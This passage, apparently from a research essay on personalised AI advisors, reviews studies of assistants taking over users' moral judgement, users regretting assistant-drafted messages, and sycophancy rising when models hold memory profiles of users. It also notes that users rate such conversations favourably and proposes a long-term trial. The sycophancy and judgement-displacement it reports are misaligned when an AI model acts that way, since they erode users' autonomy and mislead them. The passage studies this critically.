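Transcripts of the two cases could look very similar, because a transcript rarely reveals a user's own values. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion, on a four-level scale. An assistant that helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives has no such potential. The potential is moderate when a user regularly treats the assistant as the judge of right and wrong, and severe when she systematically hands moral judgement over to it. The scale measures who does the judging, not whether the user reaches the right judgement for her. An advisor that practised Lang's co-reasoning would probably get a low rating even if it changed its user's mind.

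Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. That average includes many conversations about programming. Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. A personalised advisor would mainly handle the riskier kinds of conversation.

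The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in this sample in which a user's value judgement had clearly been distorted.

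That zero is weak evidence of safety. The method could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognised it and told the assistant so in the same conversation, so it would miss someone who had fully adopted the assistant's values and had nothing to regret. If an assistant persuades a woman that her partner is "toxic" and she leaves him, she may be grateful whether the advice helped her see what she already valued or replaced her values. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty about systems that aim for a person's later approval. Regret can also mislead in the other direction, because someone may regret an honest message for a day and be proud of it a year later.

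Conversation logs have other limits. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user who asked for approval every week and gradually stopped judging for herself. They knew what users did after logging off only if the users mentioned it. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

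In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values received a much lower share, because those signs often included regret. A developer who relied on users' approval would therefore learn about the harm only when someone came back to complain.

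The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during an assistant's training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to select the best. The share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement changed little as the model chose from more replies, so training of this kind would leave the habit roughly unchanged.

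### Memory and agreement

An advisor can challenge its user only if it can disagree with her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether language models are less likely to disagree with a user when they have information about her. They collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people, gave these to the models as context, and measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is a tendency to be overly affirmative. Perspective sycophancy is the extent to which a model's answers reflect the user's viewpoint.

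Agreement sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, tended to rise when a model had information about the user, though the effect varied with the model and the type of context. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, including one of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and may behave differently.

Some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any earlier conversation in the context. A test to isolate the effect of personalisation would need to compare the accountant's profile with one of the same length about someone else.

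Perspective sycophancy increased only when the model could accurately infer what the user thought, so better inference may make this problem worse. If an advisor correctly infers that the accountant admires ambition, it may describe the new job in terms that suit that view, and she will hear her own opinion from what seems to be an independent source.

The two kinds of sycophancy could cause different problems in Lang's advisor. If the accountant announces at midnight that she is resigning, an overly agreeable advisor will support her, which is the fault Lang sees in always following a user's new values. An advisor that mirrors her established viewpoint will make it harder for her to change it, which is conservatism. A memory profile could encourage both kinds of sycophancy, and which one prevails might depend on whether she states a firm wish or asks an open question.

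More agreement would also strengthen the trust trap, in which people keep using an assistant because it matches them, even though both have fallen behind. The user-rated conversations in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that users would often not object.

Removing the profile would reduce this risk but make the advice impersonal. A developer could instead have the model answer each important question twice, once with the user's profile and once with only the facts of the decision. If the accountant saw that the first answer favoured the job and the second didn't, she would know that the recommendation depended on her profile and could ask whether the profile was right. Neither answer would be neutral, since Rahman and colleagues found that assistants without any profile influence people too. But the comparison would separate the profile's influence from the model's, which users otherwise see only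 in combination.

### Personalised and generic advice over time

None of these four studies randomly assigned people to personalised or generic advice and then followed their values for months. The long experiments on recommender systems didn't measure values, and those that measured attitudes didn't involve advice. So none of this evidence directly tests the central empirical claim against personalised advisors, that their users change less than they otherwise would.

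Researchers could test this directly by giving one group an assistant with a profile of each user's values, a second group the same assistant without the profile, and a third group no assistant. Participants would complete a values questionnaire at the start and again after a year. They should complete the second questionnaire several days after their last conversation with the assistant, so that the results don't reflect the brief shift that Rahman and colleagues observed.

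Researchers would need to look for two patterns. A model with leanings of its own would push everyone in the same direction, changing the group's average answer. A conservative advisor would keep each person near their own starting point, which might leave the average unchanged but would raise the correlation between people's first and last answers.

The second pattern is harder to detect. By standard formulas, a trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the average. It would need about 1,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting a difference in the correlation between first and last answers, if that correlation was 0.75 with generic advice and 0.80 with personalised advice.

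Even a clear result would not show that the advice was bad, because the people who changed more might have drifted or followed passing moods. The researchers would also have to ask participants whether they endorsed how they had changed or stayed the same, preferably long enough after they stopped using the assistant that it no longer shaped their answers.
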